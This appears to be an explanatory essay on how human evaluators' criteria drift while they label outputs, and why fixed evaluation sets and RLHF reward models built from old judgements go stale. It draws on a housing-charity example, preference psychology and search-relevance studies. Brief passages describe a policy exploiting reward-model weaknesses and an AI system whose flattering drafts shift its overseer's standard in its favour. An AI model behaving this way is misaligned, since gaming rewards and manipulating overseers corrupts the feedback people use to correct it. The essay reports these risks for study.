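# How overseers' goals shift during specification, and why fixed evaluation sets go out of date

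## How human judgements become tests and training signals

Much of what people want from a computer system is easier to recognise than to write down. Nobody has a formula for a useful search result or a good piece of advice, so developers ask people to judge a system's outputs. They then use these judgements as tests, to score later versions of the system, and as training signals, to push a system towards the outputs people liked. Both uses stop working well when the judges' goals change, which often happens because judging outputs is one way people find out what they want.

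An overseer is a person or group whose judgements say what a system should do and whether it has done it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) described a "human overseer" who watched two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. An overseer can be a subject expert, a paid contractor or the person who typed a search query. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human feedback, OpenAI hired 40 contractors. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) acknowledged that this fitted the model to the stated preferences of those contractors and the researchers, which is much narrower than fitting it to "human values".

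### Criteria, rubrics and labels

A housing charity might have a language model draft replies to tenants who write in about repairs, deposits or eviction, with an experienced adviser reading the drafts before they go out. Real charities work in much the same way. At Citizens Advice, a network of free advice offices in England and Wales, advisers put clients' questions to a tool named Caddy, and a supervisor edits the draft answer and presses thumbs up or thumbs down. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* describes a pilot in six offices, where supervisors approved 80% of the drafts. According to the UK government's page *Frontline services*, Caddy is in more than 40 local offices. The Money Advice Trust, a debt charity, has a model draft the letters that confirm what a client and an adviser discussed. Joseph (2026), in *Harnessing AI to transform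 Confirmation of Advice letters*, reports that of about 500 letters, over 45% could go out unchanged and another 47% needed only a few minutes' editing.

The adviser at the housing charity starts by requiring replies to be accurate and polite. Each requirement is a criterion, meaning one property on which the overseer judges an output. The standard is all the criteria in force at one time, together with their weights and the threshold for passing. The weights matter when criteria conflict, such as when the adviser must choose between a correct but curt reply and a polite one with a small mistake.

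A rubric is a written list of criteria that a human or a model applies when grading. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) expect the criteria to be in plain language, to relate clearly to each other, and to separate into independent units that different graders can check with the same result. Some rubrics give each dimension its own score. Others use yes-or-no items, such as whether a reply gives the correct notice period, so that the grader never has to rate the reply on a scale. Criteria can also have negative weights. *Autorubric* (2026) presents a software framework for rubric-based grading that subtracts a penalty when a grader finds a specified fault.

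A rubric can differ from the overseer's standard because the overseer may leave part of that standard unstated. The contractors who judged clips for Christiano and colleagues received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and supplied the rest of the standard themselves.

A label is one recorded judgement of one output or of one pair of outputs. "Reply 5: pass" is a label, and so is "reply 5 is better than reply 6". Labels hold little information. In the database that Christiano and colleagues built, each entry held two clips and recorded which one the person preferred, or that they were tied, but not the reason. The database excluded pairs that the person could not compare.

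### From judgement to test

A tenant asks, for example, how much notice a landlord must give before visiting. The draft politely gives the right period, and the adviser marks it as a pass. The charity can then reuse the question to test next year's model, with the approved reply as the reference answer. Repeating this for a few hundred questions produces a fixed evaluation set, which is a set of tasks whose labels, reference answers or rubric nobody changes after release.

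Published sets of this kind can be very large. *PRBench* (2025) contains more than 1,100 expert-written tasks in law and finance, with over 19,000 rubric criteria, or about seventeen per task. Developers also track a single product across versions. The accuracy score for GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, has risen from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%, according to its team in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). Subject experts and automated tools assessed the accuracy. The increase measures progress only if "accurate" meant the same thing for both scores.

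Search researchers have the longest experience with fixed sets, which they call test collections. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) lists three parts of a test collection: documents, queries and relevance judgements, which record which documents answer which query. In the 1960s a builder could still have people check every document against every query; one well-known collection had 1,400 documents and 221 queries. Larger collections made that impossible, so researchers turned to pooling, in which several search systems run the same queries, the organisers merge the top results from each (often the top 100), and assessors read only that pool. Pooling became the normal method through TREC, the yearly evaluation exercise that the US standards institute NIST has run since 1992. TREC's organisers tried to have the person who wrote a query judge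 its results, and many queries came with a narrative, a small rubric in the terms used above, that spelled out what would count as relevant. The narrative for a query on foreign textile imports, for example, specified that an impact on the US industry could be positive or negative and that dyeing and weaving belonged to the industry.

*NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a collection for searching across languages, still used this method, with query authors judging pools of top-ranked documents. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) note that a single assessor often handles a whole query and that many modern collections leave out the narrative. They also note that scoring treats any document outside the pool as not relevant, which is one way a collection ages.

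### From judgement to training signal

The other route more often starts from a pair of answers. The charity shows the adviser two draft replies to the same tenant, and the adviser picks one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives the usual reason for this method, which is that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In its example, taken from a public dataset, someone asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered with Jacob Zuma, who had already left office. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but the label doesn't show whether this was only for the correct name or partly for the caution.

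From many such choices developers train a reward model, a model that scores outputs and that they then use to train another model. Write r(a) for the score of output a. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

If the two outputs have equal scores, the formula gives a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives output a about a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points about 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings is used to predict who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Adding ten points to every score changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. A reward of 7 therefore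 has no meaning without another score to compare it with.

Next the developer trains the policy, the model that will talk to tenants. For any question, the policy gives a probability distribution over possible replies. During training, the policy writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Because the reward model is only an approximation, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the policy may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and get no better in people's judgement.

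The overseer is mostly absent by this stage. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts, then used its scores to train the policy on another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Developers can collect new comparisons on the improved policy and repeat the cycle. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this, but most of their comparisons came from earlier models. Relying on earlier models in this way is common. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard recipe as one in which people compare replies from the starting model only.

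Training and testing can also use the same rubric. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) surveys recent work in which developers use rubrics directly as rewards, or train reward models that apply them. A charity could therefore use one rubric to train a model and then to test it, but neither the training nor the test would cover anything missing from the rubric.

### The fixed-standard assumption

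Both routes assume that the overseer's standard stays the same between labelling and use. When someone scores or trains a model in November using judgements the adviser made in March, they proceed as if the adviser would still give the same verdicts. Staleness is the gap between the standard recorded in a set or a model and the one the overseer now holds, and both routes treat that gap as zero.

Search researchers wrote about this long ago. *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, a set of NIST lecture slides by Voorhees, lists "user information need doesn't change" among the assumptions of the test-collection method. Another slide, NIST's *Relevance Judgments*, notes that relevance can change over time for the same user. Voorhees answers critics by arguing that test collections exist to compare systems, so a difference in judgements matters only when it changes the comparison. That is a fair defence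 of a ranking, but it is less useful to a charity that wants to know what share of its replies are fit to send. It also helps little in training, where the policy moves towards whatever scored highly under the old standard.

Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, tends to build the assumption of fixed preferences into its mathematics. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that existing techniques represent a person's preferences by "a single, static reward function". *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "stationarity assumption", under which developers adopt one set of values or preferences as a target and don't update it.

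People do not always give the same answer when they judge the same case again. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked about 400 participants to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated the same six cases in every session over up to two weeks. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some of these changes surely came from tiredness or inattention rather than a change of standard, as the researchers acknowledge, and it is impossible to tell which from the participants' choices alone.

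There are still decent reasons to hold the standard fixed. Labels cost money, and if the standard changed every month, nobody could tell whether a system had improved. For some criteria, the standard may stay nearly the same for years. A reply that gives the wrong notice period, for example, stays wrong unless the law changes. The risk of relying on an outdated standard grows as people stop checking the answers. According to Stanford Law School, Citizens Advice hopes to build a bank of vetted Caddy answers that could go out without a supervisor reading them. Each answer would reflect the standard in use when somebody approved it.

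### After thirty replies

The adviser at the housing charity has now read thirty drafts, passing twenty-four and failing six. While reading them, the adviser began to worry that the replies would not help tenants enough in a dispute. Many of these tenants are about to argue with a landlord, and a tenant who can say only "the charity told me so" is in a weak position. The reply about notice before a visit was accurate and polite, but it did not name the rule that gives the tenant the right to notice. After the thirtieth draft, the adviser decides that every reply must also name the rule it relies on.

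Researchers have seen much the same thing in people who grade language models, and they use the term criteria drift when grading itself changes a grader's criteria. The thirty labels have not changed, so the notice reply is still marked as a pass. Nobody recorded which of the other passes named a rule, because nobody was looking for one.

This change may have happened because the adviser discovered a wish they had from the start, came to want something new, or became stricter about what a good answer requires.

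After the change, only some of the twenty-four passes would still be passes on a second reading. Any test or reward model the charity has already built from the old labels would therefore be based partly on judgements the charity would no longer make.

Relabelling, which means judging outputs again or judging new ones under the current standard, may not repair the damage. Relabelling thirty replies takes an afternoon, but relabelling the comparisons used to train a large reward model is a serious expense. In either case, the adviser might come up with a fourth criterion during the second reading, or might keep to the first framing merely because the old verdicts were on the screen.

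## What it means for a goal to shift

An adviser who passed a reply in March and fails it in November may want something different now, or may have misread it on one of the two days. A simple model of labelling helps separate the two possibilities.

Give every reply a score from 0 to 10 on each of its features, such as accuracy and politeness. The adviser multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the reply if the total is above a threshold. Reply x passes at time t if

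w₁(t) · f₁(x, t) + w₂(t) · f₂(x, t) + … + e > c(t)

Here f₁ and f₂ are the feature scores, w₁ and w₂ are the weights, and c is the threshold. The term e is noise, a random amount that averages zero and varies between readings. No adviser does this sum in their head, but the model lists the few things that can change when a label changes.

Suppose that in March the adviser gives accuracy and politeness a weight of 0.5 each and sets the threshold at 6. The reply about notice scores 9 for accuracy and 8 for politeness, but names no rule. A curt reply about deposits scores 9 and 2. A warm reply about repairs contains a mistake and scores 4 and 9. The last two both name their rule. Leaving noise aside, these are the totals and verdicts:

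| What changes after March | Notice reply | Deposit reply | Repairs reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.5, pass | 5.5, fail | 6.5, pass |
| Threshold rises to 7 | 8.5, pass | 5.5, fail | 6.5, fail |
| Weights become 0.8 for accuracy, 0.2 for politeness | 8.8, pass | 7.6, pass | 5.0, fail |
| Adviser takes off 5 points if a reply names no rule | 3.5, fail | 5.5, fail | 6.5, pass |
| A new law cuts the notice reply's accuracy to 1 | 4.5, fail | 5.5, fail | 6.5, pass |

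### Six reasons for a label to change

With noise alone, the adviser's verdicts vary even though the standard stays the same. The deposit and repairs replies are close to the threshold and could go either way, while the verdict on the notice reply is fairly unlikely to change. If the adviser passes a certain reply with probability p at each reading, the chance of a pass followed by a fail is p(1 − p), and the chance of a fail followed by a pass is the same. Over many replies, noise should therefore produce about as many flips in each direction. This comparison only works if the adviser rereads everything. A charity that rereads only its twenty-four passes can find only flips to fail, and might wrongly conclude that the adviser has become stricter.

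Sometimes a rating reflects only noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked at people who had rated the same chatbot answer more than once. One person scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, meaning an answer from someone who has no real opinion. In the model, all the weights are near zero for such a reply, so the noise term e determines the score.

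A threshold shift changes every borderline verdict in the same direction. When the adviser becomes stricter, replies whose totals lie between the old and new thresholds go from pass to fail, whatever their features. Comparisons between two replies don't change, because they depend only on which total is higher. A stricter threshold therefore makes the old pass rate out of date, but not a reward model trained on pairs.

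When an overseer reweights known criteria, preferences flip in both directions, as they do with noise, but the flips depend on the replies' features. In the example, the accurate, curt reply gains and the warm, mistaken one loses. Comparisons change only where the criteria conflict, because a reply that is both more accurate and more polite than another is preferred under any positive weights.

Mathematically, adding a criterion is a special case of reweighting, in which a weight moves from zero to another value. If the criterion is a requirement, such as naming the rule, replies that used to pass without the required feature now fail, and no other verdicts change. Adding a criterion causes more practical trouble than other reweighting because the charity has no old scores for the new feature.

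Facts or needs in the world can also change while the standard stays the same, so the feature scores in the formula depend on t. If Parliament lengthened the notice period, the old notice reply would become inaccurate. The flipped verdicts would all concern notice, would begin on a date anyone could look up, and would be much the same for every competent adviser. If an online form replaced letters to landlords, a well-drafted sample letter would become less useful to tenants. The three replies in the table get the same verdicts under the new law as under the new criterion, so they can't show which one changed. A fourth reply, about eviction and naming no rule, would distinguish the two.

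Finally, the system the adviser is judging can cause the change. This describes a shift's cause, so it can overlap with a threshold shift, new weights or an added criterion. The charity cannot identify this cause from the flips alone. It would need a second adviser who had spent the same months reading another system's drafts, to see whether that adviser's standard had moved too.

Much criteria drift is of this kind. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) after watching nine practitioners grade outputs. They found that some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people saw. This can be harmless, as when the housing adviser noticed the missing rules because the drafts kept leaving them out. It is more worrying when a system's outputs move the standard in that system's favour.

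### Judging the past by today's standard

Researchers who ask patients to rate their own health have studied similar changes for decades, under the name response shift. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then has the extreme pain of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3 because their idea of the worst imaginable pain has changed. This is called recalibration, and in a pass-or-fail judgement it would be a threshold shift. A second kind of response shift, reprioritization, corresponds to new weights, as when someone disabled in a car crash comes to value relationships more than physical functioning. A third, reconceptualization, corresponds to an added criterion, as when someone who has been through depression begins to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

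The field also has a method for detecting such shifts. In 1979, Howard and colleagues studied a course meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they described the course as beneficial. Howard and colleagues suspected that the participants had changed their idea of what counts as dogmatic, and proposed a "then-test", in which people who have finished a course rate how they were before it. The gap between the original rating and the retrospective one measures the shift.

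The then-test's weakness is that it relies on memory. As Vanier and colleagues explain, people who expect to have improved may remember their earlier selves as worse than they were. In an example from *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology*, a patient looks at two pain scores side by side, 8 before treatment and 5 after, and decides that the 8 should have been a 6. He may be applying a better standard, or he may have forgotten how much it hurt. He can't feel the earlier pain again to check, whereas overseers can reread what they judged, because the charity still has the March reply word for word.

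Even so, real shifts will rarely match a single row of the table. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative health studies, found that patients who redefined a concept commonly changed their priorities as well. An adviser who begins to require a named rule may also start to care more about accuracy, which would mix the two sets of flips.

### Three versions of the adviser

Suppose the adviser, who now requires every reply to name its rule, finds a draft that names a rule that doesn't exist. The adviser rechecks the replies that passed earlier, finds two more invented rules, and fails both replies. The adviser's standard already covered this fault, because if asked in March whether a reply with an invented rule was accurate, the adviser would surely have said no. The adviser has only now started looking the rules up. In the model's terms, the adviser had been using the wrong score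 for accuracy. A new criterion could also flip only the replies with one particular fault, so the charity has to ask what the adviser meant by "accurate" to tell the two cases apart. If the adviser went on to demand a link to the legislation in every reply, that would be a new criterion.

By the sixtieth draft reply, at five in the afternoon, the adviser may pass anything that looks all right. The threshold may have dropped, or the adviser may be giving less weight to accuracy, which takes time to check, and more to politeness, which is obvious at a glance. The flipped verdicts depend on a reply's place in the queue, and they disappear the next morning. Shankar and colleagues gave their grading tool an "I'm Tired" button that lets people stop grading. The tired adviser's lower threshold counts as a threshold shift under the definition, but nobody would rebuild a test around it, so knowing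 what kind of change has happened doesn't settle whether to adopt it.

A third adviser has spent six months reading drafts that praise tenants for their good sense and how well they have handled everything. Plain replies that passed in March now seem cold to the adviser, who also passes warm replies with small mistakes. On a second reading, this looks exactly like a change in how much weight the adviser gives to warmth and accuracy. If a colleague who read plainer drafts has kept the March standard, the flattering drafts are probably the cause. The adviser may sincerely say that the work has taught them how much kindness matters to a frightened tenant, and that might be true.

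### Discovered or constructed

It is hard to say whether the adviser wanted replies to name their rules all along. People who build classifiers face the same question. In *Machine Teaching*, Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) describe someone labelling web pages about gardening who counts pages of botanical gardens as examples, then later decides they aren't. They call this concept evolution, and say it can happen when rare cases turn up or when people "simply change their minds". The person's concept of gardening may always have excluded botanical gardens, or it may have left the question open until those pages came up.

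The psychologist Paul Slovic thinks the second description is often right. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), reviews evidence that people build many preferences while someone is asking about them. One experiment took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players chose between two bets:

- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, with a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, with a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5

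Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. Later the players named the lowest price they would sell each bet for. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the riskier one. If choices and prices both revealed a ranking that people already had, they should match. Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the amount they could win, while people choosing between bets think more about the odds.

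This matters for labels because reward models usually rely on choices, while tests usually rely on scores or passes. In another experiment that Slovic reports, 67% of people who chose between two road-safety programmes picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When other people filled in a missing figure to make the programmes equally attractive, their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. Similarly, an adviser might give accuracy more weight when choosing between two replies than when scoring them one at a time, without having changed their mind.

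Lichtenstein and Slovic put the thesis more cautiously in the 2006 book *The Construction of Preference*, which has the same title as the article. They write that people "sometimes" construct preferences on the spot from whatever cues are available, and that these cues can mislead them.

The economist Charles Plott defended the opposite view in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have coherent preferences but may not act on them in unfamiliar tasks. With enough incentive and experience, they make considered choices that reflect those preferences. On this account, the first thirty replies were practice, and the adviser wanted a named rule from the beginning.

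Some evidence supports Plott. Slovic acknowledges that two teams of economists eliminated the reversals between choices and prices in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. But Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, ran repeated markets without such penalties and got a mixed result. The gap between people's buying and selling prices shrank with experience, but the reversals persisted. They also warn about "shaping", in which people move their valuations towards prices they have just seen, even when those prices contain no relevant information. Shaping can make people's answers stable even if they haven't discovered anything about their preferences.

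Even if Plott is right, stable answers are weak evidence that people have found their true preferences. In *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) had 646 online participants spend a budget on imaginary fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value that the participant had to learn by buying it. People reversed their choices mostly in the early rounds and then settled, but some never tried fruits worth buying because they had underrated them at the start. The experiment shows how discovery could stall, but it can't show that people have hidden preferences to discover, because the experimenters supplied the values. *A Theory of Preference Discovery* (Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, 2025) also shows mathematically that choices eventually stabilise, but not necessarily at the person's true preferences.

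Sugden (2024) recounts in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self* that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott's method treated rational choices as needing no psychological explanation and used psychology only to explain errors. Kahneman compared this to a science of vision that explained only illusions. People overestimate distances in fog because they use blur as a cue for distance, and the same cue helps them judge distances correctly on clear days.

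Labelling work is a poor setting for discovery in Plott's sense, because the adviser rarely learns whether a tenant won the dispute and faces no penalty for an inconsistent label. Neither view has to hold for every criterion. An adviser who fails a reply for inventing a rule is applying a standard they already had, but they may well not have known how to weigh warmth against brevity until they had to choose between two replies.

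Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction. They think people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better, and expect people to construct preferences mainly on contested questions. They examined 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different ratings to identical content, and classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the constructed cases, a person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive. The counts depend on the researchers' reading of the content, since they had no record of what the raters were thinking.

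The two views differ on whether old labels were mistakes. If the adviser discovered the criterion, the March pass for the notice reply was a mistake. The charity should correct it, and the pass rate it reported in March was already too high. If the adviser constructed the criterion while reading, the pass was correct when made. The charity should then keep the old label with its date and add a new one beside it, because the two labels reflect different standards.

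The discovery and construction views also differ on what more labelling achieves. On the discovery view, later labels should tend to be better, at least while the adviser is still learning. On the construction view, labels aren't better just because they come later, and the quality of a standard depends on how the person arrived at it. Slovic quotes a recommendation that people who run surveys on the value of the environment should work "as architects", building a defensible value, and not as archaeologists uncovering an existing one.

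### A test for refinement

A charity has to decide which standard to use before psychologists settle this question. As a working test, it could count a shift as a refinement if the person endorses it after seeing both standards applied to the same outputs. The charity would pick replies on which the March and November standards disagree and show the adviser both verdicts, without saying which standard is newer. It would then ask which standard should apply to every reply, and accept "neither" or "I can't say" as answers. The adviser need not claim to have wanted the new criterion all along. The requirement to name a rule would probably pass this test, but the leniency the adviser showed when tired would not, provided that someone asks the adviser in the morning, after rest.

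In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, the economists Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow. One rule was that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. About 85% accepted such rules, while about 10% accepted deliberately absurd versions. Participants then chose between lotteries and often broke rules they had accepted. When shown a rule alongside the choices that broke it, they changed the choices in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in just over a third.

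So people can often say which of two conflicting judgements they stand by, but their answer depends on how the experimenter asks. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) dropped the absurd rules, whose presence might have made the sensible ones look better than they were. They also laid out the lotteries so that people could see what they might regret, and let everyone revisit all their choices. About 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, and 30% were mistakes. For the charity, the choice of replies and the layout of the two verdicts could therefore decide the result.

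Kahneman believed that people can often tell which of their answers is closer to their "true self". In emails that Sugden published, Kahneman gave the example of people who say they would not replace a lost theatre ticket but would still buy a ticket after losing the same amount in cash. People who met the ticket question first often switched to buying once they reached the cash question, while those who met the cash question first said they would buy in both cases. Kahneman admitted that some conflicts leave people "dumbfounded", such as choosing differently when a question describes lives lost rather than lives saved. His evidence in both cases was informal. Sugden doubts that the true self is any more stable than the choices, because people's views about which answer represents them may also depend on the context.

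The adviser who has grown used to flattering replies presents a deeper problem, because this adviser can compare both standards while rested and well informed and sincerely endorse the new one, even though the drafts have already changed the adviser. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds the same problem in policies that steer people towards a choice while claiming to make them better off in their own judgement. Sometimes the policy produces the preference that people later use to judge it. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, who is automatically enrolled in a cheap health plan and has no wish to leave it. She might have been equally content with a more expensive plan if that had been the default. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that people's own judgement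 gives no unique answer for life-changing experiences, because they might be happy with either choice.

The adviser's endorsement is circular in the same way, even though reading drafts isn't life-changing. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want changes in people's preferences to be well grounded in knowledge and protected against manipulation, as well as reflectively endorsed. The charity could show the colleague who read plainer drafts the same pairs of verdicts. But if the colleague endorses the March standard, the charity has two sincere endorsements that contradict each other, and the test offers no way to choose between them.

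## How criteria change during search

Some of the oldest evidence on whether people's standards change while they judge comes from studies of search. Some of these studies looked at people searching for material they needed, whose projects changed along with their judgements. The others looked at paid assessors who judged hundreds of documents against a fixed written topic, so a changed verdict is much less likely to reflect a changed need.

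In 1989 the information scientist Marcia Bates described searching as berrypicking. In her model, people rarely find everything they want with one query. They gather material a little at a time, and revise the query or the question behind it as they learn from what they find. Carol Kuhlthau observed school and college students in five studies and divided their searches into six stages: initiation, selection, exploration, formulation, collection and presentation. Taylor (2009), in *Relevance Criterion Choices in Relation to Search Progress*, notes that readers often treat the stages as a fixed sequence, although Kuhlthau thought people could repeat them.

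Both models suggest that a person will judge the same document differently in the first week and the tenth. This can happen because the person's need has changed, even if their criterion hasn't. Suppose a student starts an essay on housing and later narrows it to eviction. An article on mortgages that looked useful at first is now off topic, though the student still wants articles on the topic of the essay.

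### Searchers become choosier

Vakkari and Hakala (2000), in *Changes in relevance criteria and problem stages in task performance*, followed eleven students through a term-long course on preparing a master's thesis proposal. The students thought aloud while searching for literature at the beginning, middle and end of the course, and the researchers interviewed them before and after each search. According to Saracevic's (2007) review of thirty years of research on relevance, the students judged 23% of the references relevant in the first phase, 11% in the middle and 13% at the end. The researchers identified 26 criteria in the students' judgements, and the mix of criteria changed only slightly.

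This looks like a threshold shift, with the students applying much the same criteria more strictly. But they ran a new search each time, so the three percentages describe different references, and the later searches may have found less. The students also mentioned novelty more often in the later phases. As Taylor reports, Vakkari suggested that by then they already had a set of relevant documents and wanted something different. A textbook that was new to a student in September is no longer new in December, so its novelty score falls even if the student cares about novelty as much as before. The study can't separate falling scores from a heavier weight on novelty or a higher threshold.

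Vakkari and Hakala also found that the students' criteria changed more when they judged full documents than when they judged references. A reference gives a reader much less information, so a study of references alone could miss some changes.

Smithson (1994) avoided the problem of changing material by having 22 graduate students judge a total of 1,406 documents at both the start and the end of a semester-long report. According to Saracevic, 82% of the documents that the students first called relevant were still relevant at the end. This figure leaves out any documents that went from not relevant to relevant, so we can't tell from it whether the students had become stricter or were merely inconsistent. They cited only 12% of the documents they had first called relevant, but choosing what to cite is a different decision from judging relevance.

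In an older and much larger experiment, Rees and Schultz (1967) asked 184 people with some medical experience to judge documents for a simulated research project with three stages. Taylor reports that these participants also rated fewer documents relevant in the later stages. Simulating the project had the advantage of changing everyone's need in the same way at the same time. But because the need changed, the experiment can't show that the judges' standards would have shifted without that change.

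### Whether the criteria themselves change

Bateman (1998) asked 35 graduate students to rate the importance of 40 criteria at six stages of writing a research paper, and found that the ratings stayed fairly stable. Taylor objects that Bateman asked only about the sources students found most valuable. This left out borderline documents, where a change in the students' standards would mostly show up.

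Other researchers also found that some criteria appear late. Wang and White (1995) interviewed 25 academics and graduate students about their research, and identified 11 criteria in the early stages and another 8 in the later ones. In a later study of 15 experienced researchers, the same pair found that people used the greatest variety of criteria when deciding what to cite. The later criteria may not have been new, because the decision had changed too. Someone choosing what to read may not care whether a source is respectable enough to cite, even if they would have insisted on it from the start if asked about citing.

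Anderson (2005) observed two academics for two years as they judged material for their own research. Saracevic reports that Anderson sorted their criteria into ten groups, three about whether the information was appropriate and seven about where to draw the boundaries of the topic. Judging documents was partly how the two academics decided what their research was about, so it would be hard to say whether the need or the standard changed first. A study of two people can't establish how common this is.

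Taylor ran the largest set of studies, with 174 American undergraduates in total. In one, 39 students spent up to two hours finding articles on fixed and flexible exchange rates. In the other two, 82 and 53 students searched the web over several weeks for an assigned presentation. For each page, students recorded whether it was relevant, their stage of the search, and which criteria they had used from a list. Taylor concludes that the importance of criteria changes as the search moves from stage to stage. In the 82-student study, all thirteen criteria analysed had a statistically significant relationship with stage.

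The counts don't support this conclusion. When the 82 students judged pages relevant, they ticked "accuracy" this often:

| Stage | Times students ticked "accuracy" | Share of all ticks in that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 38 | 10.3% |
| Exploration | 49 | 11.9% |
| Differentiating | 18 | 9.5% |
| Extracting | 152 | 11.0% |
| Verifying | 23 | 11.2% |

Taylor tested the counts against an equal count of 56 in every stage and found a large difference. That difference is expected because the students made over half of all their ticks while extracting information, so every criterion's count is highest in that stage. Each criterion's share of the ticks in a stage barely changes from one stage to the next. A chi-square test of independence is the standard way to test whether the mix of criteria depends on the stage. For Taylor's counts of the thirteen criteria, it gives about 47 on 48 degrees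 of freedom, where chance alone would give about 48 on average.

The 53-student study, in which students also rated each criterion's importance, has the same problem. In the 39-student study, the overall test found no relationship for highly relevant documents, and Taylor found significant results only when comparing selected pairs of stages. Taylor, Zhang and Amadio (2009), in *Examination of relevance criteria choices and the information search process*, acknowledge that this study covered only a short search by people with similar backgrounds and tasks.

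Taylor's data are therefore better evidence that criteria stay the same than that they change. They can't rule out a threshold shift, because a student could tick "accuracy" at every stage while demanding more of it each time. The data also depend on students knowing and reporting which criteria they used.

Saracevic reaches a similar view from eight studies of change over time. People's criteria are fairly stable, but they select different documents at different stages and may give the criteria different weights. They also become stricter as the task becomes more focused. What counts as on topic also changes, which again makes it hard to tell whether the standard or the need has changed. Saracevic offers these conclusions as hypotheses because the researchers used different definitions and measures. Most participants were students working on assignments.

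### Partly relevant results

If judging outputs changes people's criteria, some outputs may change them more than others. Spink, Greisdorf and Bateman (1998), in *From highly relevant to not relevant*, thought that results people call partly relevant might be the important ones. They combined four studies of 55 people making their first search on a problem of their own. In three of the studies, people afterwards rated on five-point scales how much their knowledge, criteria and definition of the problem had changed.

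In the first study, 13 graduate students searched for themselves, and those who marked more items as partly relevant reported a greater change in their criteria. The second study found the same among 18 academics and graduate students who worked with a professional searcher. The professional searchers also noticed a greater change in criteria when there were more partly relevant items, which supports the self-reports because the searchers had not seen the relevance judgements. In the third study, of another 13 graduate students, those who marked more items as partly relevant reported a greater change in how they defined the problem, but did not report a change in their criteria.

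The fourth study suggests how such items could have an effect. Eleven people judged 609 items and rated 186 relevant, 174 partly relevant and 249 not relevant. One reason they gave for rating an item "partly relevant" was that it contained interesting new material but didn't directly answer their question. Reading such material might make a person realise that the question was too narrow, much as reading drafts made the housing adviser notice the missing rules.

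But people who start with a vague idea of their problem may both mark more items as partly relevant and change their minds more, without the items causing the change. In the third study, people who knew less about their problem did mark more items as partly relevant. Spink and colleagues also published only the statistically significant correlations, so the pattern may look more consistent than it was. To show that the search system caused the change, they would have needed to give similar people different results.

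They do give a plausible example of how a system could cause a threshold shift. Someone wants only material from the last five years, finds very little, and decides to accept material up to ten or fifteen years old. This person still cares how recent the material is, but has lowered the threshold because of the results.

### The same results two months later

Zhitomirsky-Geffet, Bar-Ilan and Levene (2017), in *Analysis of change in users' assessment of search results over time*, had 86 people judge the same search results for two queries twice, two months apart. The participants graded relevance on a four-point scale and ranked the results from one to ten without ties. The second time, they changed about 50% of the relevance grades and 85% of the ranks. Most of the changes were small, such as a move to a neighbouring grade.

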